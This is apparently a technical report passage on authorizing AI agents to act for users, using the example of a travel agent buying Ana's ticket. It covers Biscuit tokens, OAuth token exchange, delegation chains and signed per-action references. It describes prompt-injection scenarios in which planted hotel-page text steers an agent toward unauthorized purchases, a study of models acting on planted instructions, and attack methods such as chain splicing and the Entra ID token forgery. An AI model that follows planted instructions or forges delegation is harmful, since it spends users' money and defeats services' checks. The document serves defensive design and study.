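4. The airline checks the first signature with the server's public key, and the second with the public key in the first block.

The payment agent can't remove the second block, because it would have to present the private key that the travel agent didn't pass on. The airline needs only public keys to check the signatures, so a hotel that can also check these tokens can't make one for the airline.

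The restrictions are rules in Datalog, a simple logic language in which a program works out whether statements follow from a list of facts. Ana's limits might look like this:

```
check if price($p), $p <= 600;
check if destination("LIS"), refundable(true);
```

When the agent asks for a ticket, the airline adds its facts, such as `price(560)`. Every check in every block has to succeed. An agent might add the false fact `price(1)` in a later block, but by default the checks in earlier blocks ignore facts from later ones.

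Prakash builds his protocol's multi-agent tokens on Biscuit. The first block contains a budget ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum chain length. Each further agent adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond.

Veski and colleagues rejected Biscuit because public-key signatures take longer to compute and make tokens larger. However, the public-key design they measured wraps the whole previous token inside each new one, so the token grows by about a third with every agent and approaches 2 MB after 25 agents. Biscuit avoids that growth by adding its blocks side by side. For a purchase that involves several companies, the protection against forgery seems well worth the extra fraction of a millisecond of computation.

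Both formats are bearer tokens unless a service also requires proof that the sender holds a particular agent's key. A thief can do whatever a stolen token still permits, so an agent should narrow a token before sending it anywhere.

### The same attack with three credentials

Suppose a stranger has planted text on a hotel page and now controls what Ana's travel agent tries to do at the airline. The table compares her password, a token with the scope "tickets:buy", and a token with all the limits in the structured request above.

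| What the stranger has the agent try | Ana's password | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the email address on her account | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Buy a $3,000 ticket to Tokyo in his own name | Works | Works | Fails |
| Buy five refundable tickets to Lisbon for Ana | Works | Works | One purchase works, if the airline keeps count |
| Buy her a $590 refundable ticket with two stops | Works | Works | Works |

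A password may fail where the airline asks for a second login step, such as a code sent to Ana's phone.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured the difference between broad and narrow tokens but did not test passwords. Five small models, with three to eight billion parameters, ran ten times through each of 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Every scenario contained planted instructions. Because a model's choice can vary from run to run, Hagverdiyev recorded each request once and submitted it unchanged with each kind of credential.

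In 6,374 valid decisions, the models chose 2,054 actions outside the user's task. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of them, and the rate of harmful actions ranged from 8.9% to 37.8% depending on the model. With the narrow token, the rate was zero. Also requiring a DPoP proof brought no further benefit here, as expected, because a misled agent still has its own key.

The zero is unsurprising because Hagverdiyev counts an executed action as harmful only if it falls outside the task's permissions, so any service that enforces those permissions correctly will score zero. The ticket with two stops wouldn't count as harm. The more informative results are that the narrow tokens never blocked a permitted request, and that after a refusal the models went on safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The experiment didn't measure whether they finished the user's task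 correctly. Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions by hand, so the result doesn't show that a system could have worked them out from the user's request.

### Two agents and one budget

Intersection limits each chain separately, which isn't enough for a budget. Suppose the travel agent is in a hurry and asks two payment agents to try different airlines. It passes Ana's full limit to both:

```
Ana ($600) → travel agent ($600) → payment agent A ($600)
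Ana ($600) → travel agent ($600) → payment agent B ($600)
```

Neither chain passes on more than the travel agent received, and the intersection at the end of each is $600. One airline checks A's chain and sells a ticket for $590, and the other checks B's chain and sells one for $580. Both airlines acted correctly, but Ana owes $1,170. The two agents could have spent up to $1,200.

Ana meant that A and B together must not spend more than $600. Neither airline can check that total, because the chain it receives describes only one agent. Stronger signatures wouldn't help, since the existing ones are genuine.

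The problem also affects limits on quantity. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and allows two others to buy one each. Subramanian and Sengupta give a holiday example in which a coordinating agent has $5,000 and gives a flight agent $1,500. In their design, services check that each grant in a chain is narrower than the one before it. That check alone would still pass if the coordinator gave its flight, hotel, restaurant and car agents $4,000 each.

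The travel agent could split the budget and give each payment agent $300, which is safe but leaves neither able to buy a $580 ticket. It could instead let both agents search and give only one permission to buy, which is the best solution for a single ticket. Both methods depend on the travel agent allocating the budget correctly. Macaroons and Biscuits can't enforce this, because a holder that can narrow a token offline can also make two copies of it offline. Token Exchange requires an extra call to the authorization server, but the server receives both requests and could refuse the second.

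A more general solution is for each agent to reserve part of the budget in a shared record before it buys. Checking the budget and reserving the money have to happen in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the same $600. This requires someone to run a spending counter outside the tokens.

### Working out the scope from the task

The sentence Ana typed has to be turned into permissions. If her agent does this, the same planted text that makes it buy the wrong ticket could make it ask for the wrong permissions. Researchers at Cisco therefore moved this step to the authorization server.

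In the design of El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, a trusted proxy records the user's original request before the agent receives it. When the agent asks for permission to use certain tools, the server compares them with that record. They tested two ways of comparing:

- A *similarity matcher* has a language model describe the ideal tool for the task, and then finds the real tool whose description is closest in meaning. It approves the request if that is the tool the agent asked for and the match is close enough.
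- A *reasoning matcher* gives a language model the task and the name and description of the requested tool, and asks whether the tool is suitable.

To test them, El Helou and colleagues collected the tools of 12 public tool servers and had GPT-4o write 1,056 tasks each for one, two and three tools. They then simulated agents that asked for the right tools and for wrong ones, mostly from the same server. They also used tasks from Toucan, a public dataset.

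On their own single-tool test tasks, the similarity matcher approved only 55% of the tools that agents really needed. The reasoning matcher, also running on GPT-4o, did much better at first but got worse as tasks needed more tools:

| Tools per task | Needed tools approved, own tasks | Needed tools approved, Toucan | Approved tools that were right, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 93% |
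| 2 | 82% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 57% | 86% | 81% |

An agent usually can't finish a task if it lacks one of the tools it needs, so these errors compound. For the three-tool tasks, El Helou and colleagues report a combined false negative rate of 0.78, close to the 0.81 expected from three independent decisions that are each correct 57% of the time. They think the matcher did better on Toucan because its tasks often spell out the steps, whereas their own tasks only imply them. Ana's request is somewhere between the two in how explicitly it states the steps.

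GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. But the simulated agents picked wrong tools at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well the matcher would work against an attacker who chose a plausible one. The matcher also checks only which tool the agent requests, so it could approve "buy ticket" for Ana's task without enforcing the Lisbon destination or the $600 limit.

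Veski and colleagues used the same task collection, with 1,217 tools, and trained a small text-matching model to select at most ten for each request. Its selections included every necessary tool in 90.9% of cases, compared with 37.4% for a language model given the tool descriptions. For tools that weren't in the small model's training data, the figure was 83.5%.

The paper reports that its method removes 99.5% of unnecessary privileges, but this is relative to giving the agent every tool in the system. Of the privileges the method did grant, 75.6% were unnecessary, or about six per task. Lowering the maximum to three tools cut that share to 40.2%, but then only 67.7% of requests got everything they needed. The method also relies on agents to narrow the permissions further when passing them on, even though the permissions are meant to contain those same agents' mistakes.

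Some newer work trains models to do this narrowing. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that must decide whether satellite images justify a boundary change and assigns the image, survey and legal parts to three other agents. The trained model limited each agent to the tools and files for its part and still completed the task, while the untrained model gave them wider access. This is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the trained model withholds a tool or file that an agent needs.

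Checking whether a scope is right is difficult. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) presents 600 invented workplace requests, each labelled with the fewest permissions it needs out of 15. A language model wrote the requests in one call and the labels in another. A system that scores well therefore agrees with a model, but an employer might have chosen different permissions. A request may also have several good answers, because an agent can often complete a task in different ways that need different permissions.

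### Tasks that are hard to scope in advance

Ana's request is unusually easy to turn into limits. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives a harder example: "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". No fixed scope can express the right amount, because it depends on a balance that nobody has looked up yet. Many useful tasks are even less definite. If Ana asks for a weekend somewhere warm, the agent has to search before anyone can say which airline, city or price to allow.

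The paper itself proposes treating the user's sentence as the authorization. The bank would permit any action that faithfully carries out the task and no others, without asking the user for separate permissions. This would be more precise than a scope, but somebody would still have to decide which actions follow from the sentence, and there may be no definite answer for a request like "a weekend somewhere warm".

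South and colleagues accept that it is hard to list in advance every action that an open-ended task may need. But the accounts, folders and websites an agent can reach are usually separate things that a system can list and group, so they recommend enforcing strict limits on these resources and using plain-language instructions about the task only as a supplement. If somebody tricks the agent, it still can't access anything outside those limits.

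In the bank example, the customer could restrict the agent to transfers from her Citi account to her Chase account. A misled agent might then move the whole balance, but it couldn't send any of it to a stranger. Restricting the resource works less well for Ana, because the resource is her airline account, and an agent that may buy tickets there can spend $3,000 unless the airline also enforces a price limit. Resource limits are a good safeguard for files and accounts, but purchases also need limits on the action.

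Another answer is to grant permissions in stages, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests. The bank customer's agent would first get permission only to read the balance. If it finds $2,400, it could then ask for permission to transfer exactly $600. Similarly, Ana could let her agent search freely and approve a narrow purchase once it has found a flight. This works for many tasks that nobody could scope at the start, but the user has to be available when the agent asks.

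South and colleagues also want a person to check the limits. In their example, a user tells an agent to work in the folders about "projectAlpha" but to stay out of the financial ones. A language model turns this into a formal policy that names the folders, and the user corrects it if necessary before it takes effect. They leave testing the translation to later work. The error rates in the matching experiments suggest that the user's check will matter. Ana would probably notice a wrong city in a short purchase order, but she is much less likely to notice six unnecessary permissions in a list of tool names.

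## Delegation through several agents and organisations

Ana's travel agent and payment agent belong to different companies, and the airline may never have dealt with either. Before selling the ticket, the airline needs evidence that Ana authorised the travel agent, that the travel agent authorised the payment agent, and that the payment agent sent the request.

The most direct way to show this is a delegation chain, in which everyone who passes on authority signs a statement. For Ana's ticket it might look like this:

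```
Statement 1   Ana -> travel agent's key
              refundable ticket to Lisbon, at most $600, by Friday
              signed with Ana's key

Statement 2   travel agent -> payment agent's key
              parent: hash of statement 1
              one airline only, by Wednesday
              signed with the travel agent's key

Request       buy this ticket for $560
              signed with the payment agent's key
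```

The airline checks four things at each link:

- *Continuity.* The key that signed statement 2 must be the one that Ana named in statement 1, and the key that signed the request must be the one in statement 2. The parent hash must also match.
- *Narrowing.* Statement 2 must not give the payment agent anything that Ana withheld from the travel agent.
- *Signature.* Each signature must be valid for the exact text of its statement.
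- *Validity.* Every statement must be in force when the request arrives. If Ana's has expired, the travel agent's is worthless, whatever date it contains. (Finding out whether somebody has withdrawn a statement early is harder.)

The travel agent has thousands of customers, and the parent hash prevents a statement signed for one of them from being used for another. Suppose the travel agent once signed a statement that let the payment agent buy a ticket for Bob. Without the hash, the payment agent could attach that statement to Ana's, and the keys and signatures would all match even though the travel agent had never asked it to buy anything for Ana.

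The airline can make all these checks without having heard of the payment company, because Ana's statement contains the travel agent's key and the travel agent's statement contains the payment agent's key. The airline has to recognise only Ana's key beforehand. She could have registered it with her frequent-flyer account, or an identity provider that the airline trusts could vouch for it.

That is enough to establish permission, but the airline cannot learn from it who runs the payment company or whether the company can pay a refund. The airline needs someone it trusts to vouch for the company on both points, such as the federation authorities that the OpenID Foundation recommends.

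### What a nested actor claim shows

OAuth normally leaves this checking to authorization servers. After the payment agent has exchanged the travel agent's token for its own, the airline might receive these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "airline-authorization-server",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "airline-booking-service",
  "scope": "tickets:buy",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
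  }
}
```

Only the server that issued the token signs it. The inner "act" entry, which lists the travel agent as an earlier actor, has no signature of its own, so the airline must rely on that server for evidence that the travel agent took part. The server may have copied the entry from an incoming token. If another server had already left out an agent or added a false one, the final signature would still be valid.

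*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out two more gaps. The actor claim doesn't record the limits that applied at each step, so the airline can't see that the travel agent set a Wednesday deadline. The authorization server also writes the claim without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. To fill these gaps, the draft adds a list of delegation records to the token. The draft is an individual submission, version 00 of 6 June 2026, and expires on 8 December.

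### Chain splicing

Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) warned the OAuth working group's mailing list in late February that an honest authorization server could be led to record a delegation that never happened. Chhaya called this *chain splicing*.

In a token exchange, the server checks that Ana's subject token and the agent's actor token are each genuine, but RFC 8693 doesn't require it to check that the two belong to the same delegation. Suppose there are two real chains:

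```
Ana -> travel agent -> payment agent
Bob -> hotel agent  -> bank agent
```

An attacker has taken over Ana's travel agent and has also obtained a valid credential for the bank agent. The travel agent sends the server Ana's token together with the bank agent's credential. Both are genuine, so the server may issue a token with this history:

```
Ana -> travel agent -> bank agent
```

The bank agent was working only for Bob, but the airline receives a correctly signed token from a server it trusts, so it has no obvious reason to refuse the token.

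The travel agent could already buy tickets for Ana, so the attacker gains something only if the bank agent's name changes how the airline acts. The airline might let the bank agent skip a confirmation step, or blame it when Ana disputes the charge. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* includes an example from a software company, where a routine release appears to go through an agent meant for emergencies and so avoids the approvals that an emergency change would need.

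Chhaya expected people to object that RFC 8693 already calls earlier actors "informational only", and answered that companies use the history anyway, for audits, compliance reports and spotting unusual behaviour. A simpler answer is that the bank agent is the *current* actor in the spliced token, and the standard tells the airline to consider the current actor.

A sender-constrained token would limit the damage. If the server tied the new token to the bank agent's key, the travel agent couldn't use the token without the bank agent's help, though the false record would still exist. If the bank agent did help, the record would be less clearly false, since the travel agent would have passed Ana's authority to the bank agent, but nobody would have checked whether the travel agent was allowed to pass it on.

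Chhaya derived the weakness from the text of RFC 8693, with help from the AI systems Claude and Gemini. The write-up doesn't report a test against a working server. It shows that a server can follow the standard and still accept a spliced pair, but not how many servers would.

### The replies on the mailing list

RFC 8693 already has a partial remedy, the "may_act" claim, which lets Ana's token identify the agents allowed to act for her. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who co-wrote the proposal for naming an agent on the consent screen, agreed with Chhaya about the gap but doubted that anyone could fill in that claim in advance. A travel agent may not know which payment agent it needs until it has found a flight. Listing every possible agent would make the token very large, and the list might still omit an agent that replaced one that failed.

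Dissanayaka was considering an extra step at the authorization server instead:

1. When the travel agent finds that it needs the payment agent, it asks the server for a token meant for that agent.
2. The server checks its policy, for example whether the payment agent belongs to a highly trusted group. For a risky request it can send Ana a notification and wait for her approval.
3. The server issues a token with "payment-agent" in its "aud" field.
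4. At the exchange, the server compares that field with the "sub" field of the actor token. The bank agent's credential doesn't match, so the exchange fails.

Chhaya thought this was the right approach but described several ways it could still go wrong. The travel agent could request a token meant for the bank agent in step 1, so the policy check in step 2 is essential. A token with several audiences would match several agents, and one with no audience would leave the server nothing to compare. A large company may also run many copies of its agent, so a token meant for "payment-agent" might arrive with a credential for "payment-agent-47", and the server would need a way to link the two. When several companies' servers are involved, a later server can't verify whether an earlier one made the comparison.

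Each new agent also adds a call to the authorization server, and no agent can delegate to another while the server is down.

Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied on 12 March that most of these choices were risk decisions for whoever runs the server. Agents choose their steps as they go, so a server can't know for certain which agents will later need a token. He doubted that one rule would suit every case, and he supported more security guidance but not new mandatory requirements in Token Exchange. He wanted a separate draft to standardise chains of actors, but noted that a chain that serves as an audit trail also discloses past dealings.

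Chhaya accepted that the complex cases depend on how each company sets up its systems, and asked only that the specification describe the attacks and give some default advice. To Chhaya's knowledge, no mainstream authorization server checks the integrity of delegation chains, because nobody has told the developers to look for the problem. That seems a fair answer to Lombardo, since a company can hardly decide whether to accept a risk it doesn't know about.

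### The Entra ID flaw

Chhaya's original message cited a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID as a real-world precedent. Entra ID manages logins for organisations, each of which has its own directory, called a *tenant*. Mollema (2025), the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *One Token to rule them all* that it could have let him act as any user in almost any tenant. The possible exceptions were tenants in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which he couldn't test.

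Some Microsoft services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users. When the email service Exchange needed to call another service on a user's behalf, it obtained a signed actor token and put it inside an unsigned token that named the user. Exchange wrote the outer token itself, so with one actor token it could act as anyone in the tenant for 24 hours. Nobody could revoke the actor token during that time.

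Mollema requested an actor token in his own test tenant and wrote an outer token that named a different tenant. The Azure AD Graph API, an older directory management service, didn't check that the actor token came from the tenant he was trying to enter. He also needed the other tenant's identifier, which is public, and an internal number for one of its users, which he says an attacker could have guessed in minutes to hours.

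An attacker acting as an administrator could have taken over the whole tenant. Reading the tenant's directory would have left no trace in the tenant. Changes usually left a record, but it confusingly combined the administrator's account name with the display name of Exchange.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft's advisory of 4 September, which states that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve", and complains that this wording hides how much harm an attacker could have done. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records, but customers can't confirm that because they had no logs of who read their directories.

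Mollema put one genuine token inside an outer token he could write himself and sent both to a service that skipped a check. This wasn't chain splicing, because no authorization server combined tokens from two delegations, yet Chhaya's write-up lists the case as real-world validation. Lombardo made much the same objection, and Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than the first message had suggested.

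Lombardo also argued that requiring a signature on the outer token would have prevented the flaw, but that depends on who signs it. Mollema could add a credential for Exchange in his own tenant, so a signature made with that credential might not have stopped him, whereas comparing the two tenants would have.

The airline could also wrongly accept a token that a payment company's server has signed for somebody who has never been its customer. The signature is genuine and the company is on the airline's list of trusted signers, but the company has no authority to vouch for that person. The airline therefore needs to know which people each signer may vouch for, as well as which signers to trust.

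### Signed step proofs

Two drafts from 2026 would give the airline better evidence about earlier agents than a nested actor claim does. In one of them, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the agents themselves sign. Each task has an identifier that stays the same through every exchange. An agent joins the chain only when it acts toward another party, not when it receives a token. The payment agent therefore joins when it exchanges its token for one to use at the airline.

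The draft has a "declared" version, in which the airline still relies on the authorization server's word about the chain. The "verified" version adds two things:

1. When an agent acts, it signs a *step proof* with its own private key.
2. The server checks the proof and updates a *commitment*, a running hash that ties the new step to the ones before it. The airline receives the commitment in the token.

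If the payment company later denies that its agent took part, an auditor can produce the proof, but only if someone has kept it, because nobody can recover a proof from a hash. The airline can also sign an acknowledgment that it accepted responsibility for a request, without joining the chain.

Step proofs would make splicing harder. A stolen copy of the bank agent's credential would no longer be enough, because the attacker would also need a proof for Ana's task signed with the bank agent's private key. Step proofs wouldn't help if the bank agent cooperated with the attacker.

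Both versions let the server disclose the whole chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. The travel company might not want the airline to see which price-comparison agents it uses. But if the token hides an agent the airline distrusts, the airline can't refuse requests that passed through it. Prasad and colleagues expect some services to make decisions based on the path, which plain Token Exchange doesn't allow. Version 01 of their draft, an individual submission, is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December.

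### Actor receipts

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, has the authorization servers sign instead of the agents. A server that adds an agent to the chain also issues a signed *receipt* for that step. Suppose the travel company's server made the first receipt and the payment company's server added this one (some fields are left out):

```
{
  "iss": "payment-company-server",
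  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent", "iss": "payment-company-server" },
  "prh": "hash of the travel company's receipt",
  "token_id": "identifier of the token issued at this step"
}
```

The airline receives both receipts with the token. It checks their signatures, compares the agents' names with the nested actor claim, and uses "prh" (previous receipt hash) to confirm that the receipts belong together in that order. The payment company can't alter the travel company's receipt, because it doesn't have the travel company's key. But it could leave the receipt out, so an airline that needs the full history has to reject tokens with fewer receipts than actors.

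The airline must already have each receipt's signer on its list of trusted issuers before it fetches the signer's keys. Receipts therefore don't help the airline deal with a company it doesn't already know, unlike the chain of statements that began with Ana's key.

A valid set of receipts proves only that trusted servers recorded the delegation steps, not that the current token's scope or expiry date applied at the earlier ones. If an honest server mistakenly accepts a spliced pair of tokens, it will also sign a receipt for the false step.

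Ana may be "ana" at the travel company and "customer-4471" at the payment company, so the draft lets older receipts use a different name for her. McGuinness warns that a receipt from another customer's chain could then be mistaken for part of Ana's if the same agent appears in both. The airline must not base its decision on the older receipt unless it can confirm that both names refer to Ana.

The April 2026 draft is an individual submission intended as an experiment, and was due to expire on 29 October.

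### Crossing between organisations

The OAuth working group has adopted three drafts that deal with different trust boundaries. A *trust domain* here means a set of systems that rely on the same authorization server, usually because one organisation runs them.

*Identity and Authorization Chaining* covers the boundary between two domains. Suppose the payment company and the airline each have an authorization server. In the method of Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, the request crosses like this:

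1. The payment agent finds out which authorization server the airline uses.
2. It sends its current token to the payment company's server and specifies the airline's server as the target.
3. The payment company's server returns a signed *authorization grant*, a JWT meant for the airline's server. In the draft's example it lasts 60 seconds.
4. The payment agent presents the grant to the airline's server.
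5. The airline's server checks the signature, makes sure that the payment company may issue such grants, and works out which customer the grant refers to. If it can't identify the customer, it must refuse.
6. The airline's server issues an access token, which the payment agent uses at the booking system.

The booking system receives tokens only from its own server, so it needs no new software to read another company's tokens. The grant should be addressed to only one server. Otherwise, the airline's server could present it to a third company and obtain access there.

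Either server may add, change or remove claims. This lets the airline's server replace "ana" with her frequent-flyer number. Removing claims also protects privacy. In the draft's example, a bank tells a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit but not that she has a premium account. But the airline then doesn't see what the payment company originally received. The draft also doesn't define a format for the translated claims, so the two companies have to agree beforehand on what a claim such as "max_price" means.

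This is the most mature of the three drafts. The IETF (2026) set 11 May as the deadline for final comments on publishing it as a Proposed Standard. Version 17 followed in July and expires on 20 January 2027.

The *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* covers applications from different companies that rely on the same identity provider. Suppose Ana is travelling for work, and her employer's identity provider logs her in to both the travel app and the airline's corporate site. The travel app sends the identity provider proof of Ana's login and receives a grant, which it exchanges for an access token at the airline's authorization server. This lets the employer decide centrally which apps may connect. According to version 02, which Lombardo quoted in March 2026, the airline's server should not issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the app presents the grant again or gets a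 new one from the identity provider. This works less well for Ana's holiday, because there is no employer's identity provider to connect the companies.

*Transaction Tokens* describes tokens that stay within one domain. After the airline accepts the payment agent's request, its booking system may need to call separate services for fares, seats and payment. The airline's token service issues a short-lived signed token that identifies Ana and describes the transaction, and the internal services pass that along instead of the access token. A compromised seat service then has no token it could use outside the airline.

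| Draft | Boundary it covers | Whose signature the receiving side must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Between two domains with their own authorization servers | The other domain's authorization server |
| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | Between applications that share an identity provider | The shared identity provider |
| Transaction Tokens | None, since they stay inside one domain | The domain's own token service |

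A single purchase could use more than one of these. The payment agent might reach the airline through identity chaining, and the airline might then use Transaction Tokens internally.

### Whether to extend OAuth

With identity chaining, every boundary between companies has a server on each side, and the two companies have to trust each other's keys before the agent arrives. If 50 payment companies want to deal with 200 airlines, they could need 10,000 separate arrangements, although a federation would reduce the number. The alternative is a self-contained chain, like the one that began with Ana's key. Any service can check such a chain if it knows the first key and understands the format. Biscuit tokens and Prakash's protocol work in roughly this way.

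One reason to use servers is that companies already run them. Unlike a self-contained chain of signatures, a server can also prompt Ana about a new payment agent, block a second purchase from the same budget, or hide her other dealings from the airline. A self-contained chain normally shows the airline every link, and two agents can each present a valid chain for the same $600.

With self-contained chains, the airline doesn't have to trust an intermediary's account of what happened. It can check the travel agent's own signature and show it to a third party in a dispute. Agents can also pass on authority when a server is slow or unavailable. Chhaya favoured a check at the server for most purposes, but thought signed records made in advance would work better in places with unreliable connections.

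The best way to delegate depends largely on whether the parties already know each other. An employer with a fixed set of suppliers can arrange keys once and benefit from central control. If a payment agent comes from a company the airline has never heard of, the airline needs another way to check the agent's authority. A delegation chain that starts from Ana's own key can provide this without a contract between the companies.

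Commenters on NIST's February 2026 concept paper disagreed in a similar way. Biometric Update reports that NIST received around 650 emailed responses and that a majority preferred to build on existing standards, but it gives no figure for the size of that majority. The respondents chose to write in, and some of them sell products in this area, so their preference shows where much of the industry is heading but doesn't settle which design is safer.

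NIST has since published a summary of the comments and still invites feedback on a rolling basis on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

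## Signing each action with a reference to the delegation

A delegation chain shows that an agent may do certain things for Ana, but not that a particular request is one of them. The agent can link each request to Ana's permission by including a reference to that permission in the request and signing both together.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the travel agent buys the ticket itself instead of using a payment agent. Ana first signs a delegation statement, D:

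```
from        Ana's public key
to          travel agent's public key
use at      the airline
permits     buy one refundable ticket to Lisbon for Ana, at most $600
expires     end of Friday 9 October 2026
random      5e1b90c4
signature   made with Ana's private key
```

For each action, the travel agent then builds a message m and signs it with its own key:

```
h = hash(D without its signature)
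m = (method, address, hash(body), time, nonce, h)
s = sign(travel agent's private key, m)
```

The body is the order, which gives the flight, fare type, passenger and price. The method and address specify what the agent wants the airline's system to do and where. The nonce is a random value the agent uses only once. The last part, h, is the *per-action reference*, which identifies the delegation statement the agent relies on for this order.

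The agent sends the airline the body, m and s, and a copy of D if the airline doesn't have one. It can do this with HTTP Message Signatures by putting h in a header and signing that header along with the rest.

Both sides have to hash exactly the same text. JSON lets a program reorder fields or add spaces without changing the meaning, but either change produces a different hash. Some accented letters also have two possible encodings. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) avoids these differences by fixing the order of the fields, removing the spaces and requiring one encoding.

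### What the airline checks

When the order arrives, the airline goes through these steps and refuses the order if any of them fails:

1. It finds the delegation statement whose hash is h, either in its own records or in the copy that came with the request.
2. It verifies the signature on D with the public key that Ana registered with her account.
3. It confirms that D names this airline and hasn't expired. (Ana may also have withdrawn D early, which takes a separate lookup.)
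4. It verifies s with the agent's key from D, and not with a key that the caller supplies.
5. It compares the method and address in m with those of the request it received, hashes the body, and compares that hash too.
6. It confirms that the time is recent and that it hasn't seen the nonce before, and then stores the nonce.
7. It compares the order with the limits in D, using its own price for the flight.

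The airline checks the signature before it stores the nonce because otherwise anyone could fill its storage with made-up nonces. If every check passes, the airline sells the ticket and charges Ana, whose key is on D.

The table shows what happens to Ana's purchase and to several altered versions of it.

| What the airline receives | What happens |
|---|---|
| The agent's order for a $560 refundable ticket | The airline sells the ticket |
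| The same order, after a machine behind the airline's gateway has changed the price to $590 | Refused, because the body doesn't match its hash in m |
| The same altered order, with a new body hash in m as well | Refused, because the agent's signature doesn't match m |
| An order for $640 that the agent itself signed | Refused, because D allows at most $600 |
| The $640 order with a copy of D that allows $6,000 | Refused, because the copy's hash isn't h |
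| The original $560 order again, a minute later | Refused, because the airline has already seen the nonce |
| The original $560 order again, the next day | Refused, because the time in m is too old |

The agent could also sign a new order, with a new nonce, for a second $560 ticket. That order would pass every step above, so the airline also has to record that the agent has used D.

Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, writes a verifier's job as a function:

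```
Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → {true, false}
```

The function's inputs are C, the set of credentials; π, the proof that the caller controls the right keys; Δ, the delegation chain; P, the verifier's policy; and S, the current status of the credentials. The function should return "true" only if the chain authorises the action, but the action isn't one of the inputs. If each action is signed with a reference to the delegation, the airline can add the signed request as a sixth input, so that the answer applies only to this order.

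### One agent, two customers

The reference matters most when one agent has permissions from several people. Suppose Ben has also signed a statement for the same travel agent. His allows one ticket to anywhere, refundable or not, for at most $900, and it doesn't name a passenger.

The agent signs an order for a $640 non-refundable ticket to Lisbon, with Ana as the passenger. If the order doesn't refer to a delegation, the airline can only verify that it came from the agent's key and then look up the permissions for that key. It finds one from Ana and one from Ben, and only Ben's covers the order. The airline might then charge Ben for Ana's trip or charge Ana for a ticket she had ruled out, even though the proof of key possession is valid in both cases.

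If the order contains the hash of Ana's statement, the airline applies only her limits and refuses.

The agent could still refer to Ben's statement by mistake, or because a hotel page misled it. The airline would then probably sell the ticket and charge Ben. The reference wouldn't prevent this, but Ben could show the travel company a signed record of whose permission the agent used. He could have prevented the mistake by naming a passenger.

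The airline in this story has the same problem as the Tymshare compiler. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, warns that the same confusion can happen within a single delegation. Suppose Ana's statement covers both her personal airline account and her employer's, and the order specifies the account separately. Somebody who can influence that choice could have the agent charge her holiday to her employer. Bucci and colleagues propose that the agent first delegate to itself by signing a narrower statement that covers only her personal account, then refer to that statement in the order.

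A DPoP proof also refers to a particular permission, by including a hash of the access token. But an authorization server issued that token, whereas Ana signed D herself. The proof also doesn't cover the order.

### Sending the statement or only its hash

A SHA-256 hash, the usual kind, takes up 32 bytes, less than a full delegation. In Prakash's agent identity protocol (AIP), a chained token takes about 450 to 520 bytes before anyone passes it on, and about 2,200 to 2,450 bytes after five delegations. These all fit within the 8 KB limit Prakash gives for HTTP headers, so size matters mainly to an agent that makes thousands of requests.

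The airline can't check the order from the hash alone, because the limits are in D. It needs a copy of D, either kept from an earlier request or supplied by someone else. It doesn't have to trust the supplier, since it can hash the copy and compare the result with h. If it has no copy and can't get one, it can't sell the ticket.

*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares several existing designs, which differ in how the service gets the delegation chain. With zCaps, a format for signed permissions, the agent sends the whole chain with each request. With UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), the agent sends hashes, and the service finds the matching delegations in its own storage or on the network. With KYA-OS, a design for agents that use MCP tool servers, the agent sends a locator that the service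 uses to fetch the chain from a registry.

The agent has to sign the hash whichever it sends. If it signed only the order and attached D separately, someone controlling a machine along the way could replace Ana's statement with Ben's. Both statements are genuine and name the travel agent's key, so the airline couldn't detect the swap.

Sending D also tells the airline that Ana would pay up to $600 for a ticket it was about to sell for $560. Sending a hash of D instead doesn't solve this, because the airline still needs the limit to check the price. Another party, such as an authorization server, could compare the price with the limit and answer only yes or no, but the airline would then have to trust that answer.

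A hash also does little to hide the text from outsiders who can guess it. Somebody with h could try "at most $500", "at most $550" and so on until the hashes matched. The random value in D prevents this.

For Ana's single purchase, the agent should send D and sign its hash. An agent that buys from the same airline every day could send D the first time and only the hash after that.

### Tying the delegation to two identities

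South and colleagues use hashes for a different purpose. Their scheme has three tokens:

- The *user's ID token* is the ordinary token that an OpenID Provider issues when Ana logs in.
- The *Agent-ID token* describes the agent. It can be as short as a unique identifier or include the agent's abilities and limitations.
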